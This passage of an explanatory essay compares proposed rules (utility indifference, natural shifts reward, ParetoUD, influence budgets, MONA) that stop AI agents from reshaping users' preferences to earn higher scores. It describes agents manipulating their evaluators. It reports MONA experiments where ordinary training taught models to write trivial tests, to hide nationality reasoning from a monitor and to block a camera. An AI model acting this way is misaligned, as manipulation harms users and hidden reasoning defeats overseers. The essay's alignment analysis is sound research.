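| Charlie | frighten him on the first day | below −50 | above 0 | 0 |

Both corrections remove the incentive in the case of the generous self. That self likes inaction best, so both benchmarks are 250, and influencing the person loses the agent 5 points instead of gaining it 195.

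The inaction correction strengthens the agent's incentive to influence Bob. Influenced Bob gives inaction $-100H$, so subtracting his benchmark raises the score for constant influence from $100H$ to $200H$. Natural Bob's benchmark is $10H$, so the score for inaction falls to zero. The agent's gain from converting him therefore grows from $90H$ to $200H$. Because the correction rewards improvement over inaction as judged by the person's final preferences, the agent can score highest by giving the person preferences that rate inaction very low.

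The best-case correction produces a tie because either version of Bob can get exactly what he wants, so training could produce either policy. Even slight uncertainty about Bob's final preferences can break the tie. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that Bob, left alone, picks up the theories elsewhere just before he gives his verdict. He would then rate a record of inaction at $-100H$ when he could have given $100H$, a shortfall of $200H$, so inaction averages $-2H$. Constant influence still scores 0, so the agent converts him. If instead each attempt at influence works with probability 0.3, inaction scores 0 and any attempt averages less, so the agent leaves him alone at every horizon. In general, the correction favours the version of Bob that the agent can be most certain of satisfying completely.

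The corrections have a worse fault in Charlie's case. The uncorrected score discourages the agent from frightening him about dehydration, because that makes him miserable. But the best-case correction favors frightening him. His original self counts as hard to satisfy, because he can't get the two units a day he wants unless the agent frightens him, while anxious Charlie gets the best record available to him. The inaction correction also favors frightening him, because anxious Charlie, though unhappy, would still rather have drunk two units than one. By removing differences in how generously each self scores, the corrections also remove the only evidence in the score that one self is worse off than another.

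These corrections resemble utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed for AI systems that people need to be able to switch off. It adds a compensating term to the agent's score so that the agent expects the same score whether or not people press a shutdown button. Nate Soares and colleagues (2015) analysed the idea in *Corrigibility*.

A version of the compensation adapted to Bob would be calculated just after each action. If the action turns him into a conspiracy theorist, the agent's score becomes what it could still have earned from natural Bob had the same action failed to change him. Influencing him at the first step then earns at most $-100 + 10(H-1) = 10H - 110$, which is 110 points less than leaving him alone. The best-case correction ends in a tie because it lets influenced Bob judge his own conversion, whereas this method still counts natural Bob's objection to it.

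Soares and colleagues found a weakness in the shutdown case, which is that an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the shutdown button working. It would likewise have no reason to stop someone else from converting Bob. It would also still give Derek the first push into poetry, because his present self wants it.

### The person who would have existed without the agent

Another approach takes the choice of evaluator out of the agent's hands. Carroll and colleagues call it natural shifts reward. It scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that step if the agent had done nothing throughout:

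$$U_{\mathrm{NS}}(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} \mathbb{P}(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\mathrm{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The agent's actions don't affect the probabilities in this formula, so it can't gain by changing who does the scoring. Natural Bob would have stayed natural, so he scores every step and the agent doesn't try to change him. Armstrong and colleagues' "counterfactual" method has the same aim and can make any process for learning a reward function uninfluenceable.

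Unlike initial-preference scoring, this rule takes account of changes of mind that the agent did not cause. For example, the therapy chatbot no longer gains by encouraging its user's unhealthy thought patterns after the point when he would have started to question them without the chatbot.

When Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy under the step-by-step version is to influence him once and then stop. Inaction would return him to his natural state after one step, so his influenced preferences are used to score step 0 and his natural preferences are used to score the rest. An agent that replans at every step never stops influencing him, because each new plan starts with influenced Bob again. Carroll and colleagues list this as one of the cases where replanning changes the result.

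A version closer to the final-preference objective avoids the problem. It scores the whole record by the preferences the person would have had at step $H$ without the agent. For Bob, these are natural Bob's preferences whichever way he starts, so the agent leaves him alone from the first step, even if it replans. This version also keeps some of the benefit of hindsight, because those preferences reflect what the person would have learned over the whole episode, but not what they could have learned only with the agent.

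Neither version stops the agent from changing a person to satisfy the preferences they would have had if the agent had done nothing. If their preferences would have stayed the same under inaction, those are their initial preferences, and the rule fails in the same way as initial-preference scoring does with Derek, Charlie and the clickbait recommender.

It also requires knowing how a person's preferences would have developed without the system, which nobody can observe once that person uses it. A company could keep a randomly chosen group of people off the system and measure how their preferences develop. This would show what happens on average, but not what Bob would have come to think.

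### Forbidding any departure

Since an untouched evaluator doesn't guarantee an untouched person, a designer could prohibit the influence itself. The constrained objective of Carroll and colleagues maximizes the real-time score, but only among policies that leave the person's development as it would have been:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[U_{\mathrm{RT}}(\xi)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\mathrm{noop}})$$

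The final-preference score could replace the real-time one. In Bob's case the result is the same, because any influence changes his development and only inaction satisfies the constraint.

The constraint has to cover $\theta_H$, which Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence leaves out. Otherwise, a recommender could serve clickbait on the last step without violating the constraint, although they list serving only news as the best policy here. A final-preference agent could also replace the evaluator on the last step.

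Even the full constraint has a loophole, because it compares probabilities and not individual people. An assistant could make each user like whichever of two products it happens to recommend and still satisfy the constraint, as long as the overall share of users who prefer each product stayed the same. This assistant would also score higher than one that had to guess each user's taste.

The rule forbids many helpful actions. A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods, so an agent could not teach a child to like fractions, correct a patient's mistake about a medicine if that would alter what they want, or cheer someone up. It could still book Bob's train or repair his printer, provided this left his cognitive state as it would otherwise have been. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues study, inaction is the only optimal policy under this rule.

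### Requiring every self to agree

Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that permits influence when every version of the person would welcome it. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if every reachable cognitive state rates it at least as highly as inaction:

$$V_\theta(\pi) \geq V_\theta(\pi_{\mathrm{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Inaction always passes this test. To avoid settling for it needlessly, the ParetoUD rule picks a policy that is Pareto efficient among those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for all the others.

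Carroll and colleagues illustrate the ParetoUD rule with Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI system can persuade Taylor to do either, or leave things as they are. The present Taylor likes both careers equally, but a future Taylor would prefer whichever career he or she had taken up. No option is best for the present Taylor, the cook and the teacher alike, but all three rank being stuck last. ParetoUD therefore allows the system to encourage either career, whereas a ban on all influence would leave Taylor stuck. A final-preference agent would choose whichever career produced the self who gave the higher rating. ParetoUD doesn't choose between the two careers, though Carroll and colleagues suggest that voting rules might.

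An advantage of ParetoUD is that it never compares one self's points with another's. Each self only ranks the policy against inaction, so no self can gain influence over the result by giving higher ratings. In the example of the generous self, the rule selects inaction, which both selves want.

It also selects inaction for Bob. Each act of influence loses 110 points by natural Bob's ratings, so he vetoes all of them. Tired Diana likewise vetoes the nudges to exercise, and a child who hates reading lessons would veto the lessons. Help that is unwelcome at first fails the test, even if the person would later be glad of it.

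Even selves who will probably never exist have a veto, as long as some policy could bring them about. A more capable system can bring about more of them, so more selves can veto its actions. Final-preference scoring has the opposite problem, since each additional self gives the agent another chance of a high rating. Kanwal and Tran expect ParetoUD to recommend inaction often in real situations. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative, but suggest that if no action passes, the designer should reconsider whether to build the system.

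Despite its caution, ParetoUD lets the agent frighten Charlie. His original self wanted to drink two units, and his anxious selves also think two better than one, so they all prefer the agent's policy to inaction. The anxiety makes Charlie's life worse, but it appears to lower his ratings of both policies equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess, but it shows that all of a person's selves can approve a change that leaves the person much less satisfied.

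### A budget for influence

If a ban rules out too much, a designer could allow a limited amount of influence. Kanwal and Tran measure it by comparing the person's average preferences under the agent's policy $\pi$ with their average preferences under a baseline policy $\pi_0$. With $d$ as some measure of distance between preferences, the difference at step $t$ is

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

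They then set a limit $B$ on the total over the episode and a limit $\delta_{\max}$ on the difference at any one step:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \Delta_\theta(t) \leq B \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_\theta(t) \leq \delta_{\max} \;\text{ for every } t$$

They say the second limit controls the speed of change, but as written it caps how far the person can be from the baseline. In the Overcooked kitchen, where a person who likes only plates moves to $\theta = 1/2$ after delivering one onion, a cap of 1/2 would allow that whole jump at once. It would then forbid any further movement towards onions, however slow. A true speed limit would cap how much the person's difference from the baseline changes from one step to the next.

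To apply the budget to Bob, let natural be 0 and influenced be 1, with inaction as the baseline. Each act of influence uses one unit of the total budget. Over ten steps, a final-preference agent with a fixed plan must influence Bob at least six times to beat inaction, so a total budget of 5 protects him from any such plan.

This limit doesn't protect Bob if the agent may act at random. Suppose the agent tosses a coin at the start, then either influences Bob at every step or leaves him alone throughout. His average state is 1/2 after each of the ten actions, so this policy also uses exactly 5 units. Its score averages 550, compared with 100 for inaction. Adding a per-step cap of 0.1 only makes conversion rarer, because the agent can still convert Bob completely with probability 1/10 and average 190. Applied to a million users, such a cap would permit 100,000 complete conversions.

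Averages can hide other changes too. If the agent pushes half its users towards one political extreme and half towards the other, their average position may not change. Applying the limits to each person separately would fix both problems, but the designer would then need to know how each person would have developed under the baseline.

The total budget also works poorly for final-preference scoring because it counts a change at every step for which it lasts. A late change therefore uses little of the budget, although it can replace the evaluator just as well as an early one. In the case of the generous self, one act of influence at the last step uses a single unit and raises the score from 50 to 245. The cap on individual steps limits this more effectively because it also applies to the final state.

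Somebody has to choose the baseline and the limits, and the choice can decide the result. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. They concede that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when the person's development already involves addiction, discrimination or violence. A company could choose its current product as the baseline, and the influence that product already has would then count as zero.

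Letting the user decide again raises the question of which self to ask. Bob would set a tight limit before his conversion and might ask for a loose one after it. It would probably be better for users to set their limits before they start, within bounds that someone other than the company sets, but this again gives the initial self more authority than the later one.

Kanwal and Tran combine the budget with other conditions, two of which are relevant to Bob. One requires that the person's final self not be too dissatisfied with the record. Influenced Bob would readily accept constant influence, so this condition doesn't protect him. The other, epistemic integrity, requires that factual error in the beliefs behind a person's preferences not be expected to grow. Conspiracy theories would violate this condition, but a nudge to exercise would not. It can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's because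 it uses information the four rewards leave out, namely what the person believes and what the evidence supports. Kanwal and Tran advise caution where reliable evidence is scarce.

### Approval before the outcome

A designer can also move the verdict forward in time. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method whose name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An overseer rates each action according to how useful they expect it to be in the long run, without seeing how it turns out. Training then rewards the agent for that action alone and ignores all later rewards. At step $t$ the agent chooses the action that maximizes

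$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

where $r^I$ is any immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The foresight comes from the overseer, so the agent can still learn a long plan if the overseer understands why each step is worth taking.

Suppose natural Bob is the overseer and gives his approval before the action affects him. The agent then doesn't influence him at any horizon, because later approval can't make up for his objection. But if he gives his rating after seeing the conspiracy material, influenced Bob is the evaluator again. So the approval has to come before the action affects the person giving it, as well as before its long-run outcome.

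Farquhar and colleagues analyse the method using the concept of instrumental control incentives, which also distinguishes useful changes from side effects. They prove that an agent trained this way has such an incentive on its current state, immediate reward and approval, but not on any later state or reward. An agent trained in the ordinary way has incentives on all of these. The method therefore removes the incentive to change a person now so that they will approve later, but leaves the incentive to persuade the overseer that the present action is a good idea.

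MONA was tested in three small environments. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The model was rewarded for writing valid and correct tests, but not for writing tests that covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of better tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but did much better on the separate tests. The result comes from ten training runs of each method.

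In the second environment, the same kind of model reviewed loan applications while a monitor checked its working for references to the applicant's nationality, which affected how loans performed. Ordinary training taught the model to encode the nationality secretly, and MONA did not. In the third, a grid world, an agent could obstruct a camera and collect its reward twice for moving a block. Ordinary training again taught the agent this trick, and MONA prevented it.

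Farquhar and colleagues also report that MONA can work well even when the overseer's foresight is noisy, and that the multi-step tricks can return if approval depends on observed outcomes. The programming environment is the closest to Bob's case, because the agent's first action shapes the standard used to judge its second. But none of the environments includes a person whose preferences change, so the experiments support the general mechanism and don't measure how it affects an agent's influence over people.

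The requirement to ignore outcomes conflicts with the main argument for final preferences, which is that people learn from experience how good something was. An overseer could study what happened to earlier users before rating actions for new ones. But if the company kept retraining the system on such ratings, outcomes would again influence the score, much as repeated retraining can make a short-sighted recommender behave like a far-sighted one.

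Farquhar and colleagues describe other limits of MONA. It can't correct sycophancy in a single reply, because the sycophancy happens within one step. The agent also won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players took for a blunder and later judged brilliant. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they thought those systems could do only limited harm.

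The effect of requiring advance approval also depends on who gives it. Derek approves of the push into poetry while he is ambitious, but not once he has become an unhappy poet, so an assistant that asks him before every step would keep pushing him into poetry and letting him out again. An outside overseer could settle on one course for him, and could approve nudges for Diana but not conspiracy theories for Bob. However, the overseer would then have to judge which influence is legitimate, which the formal rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

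The table sets the rules side by side.

| Rule | Incentive removed | Incentive left | Information required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix final and initial selves | converting Bob, if the final self has at most 0.55 of the weight | creating a much more enthusiastic or generous self; keeping Bob influenced if he starts that way | both selves' ratings, on a common scale |
| Subtract the final self's rating of inaction | creating a self who only gives higher ratings | creating a self who would have hated inaction | every possible final self's ratings; a definition of inaction |
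| Subtract the final self's best possible total | creating a self who only gives higher ratings; for Bob, a tie | creating a self who is easier to satisfy | the best policy for every possible final self |
| Utility indifference | gaining from the change of evaluator itself | changes that the earlier self wants | what the earlier self would have said if the change had failed |
| Score by the self who would have existed without the agent | replacing the evaluator | changing the person to please that self | how the person would have developed alone |
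| Forbid any departure from that development | influence that alters the probability of any development | matching new preferences to what the agent offers | how the person would have developed alone, and how they develop with the agent |
| ParetoUD | influence that any reachable self ranks below inaction | changes that every self ranks above inaction but that leave the person less satisfied | every reachable self's ratings; a definition of inaction |
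| Bounded influence | average changes beyond the limits | converting a few people completely; changing people late | a measure of distance, a baseline and two limits |
| Advance approval | changing people now to win approval later | persuading the approver now | an approver who can foresee consequences |
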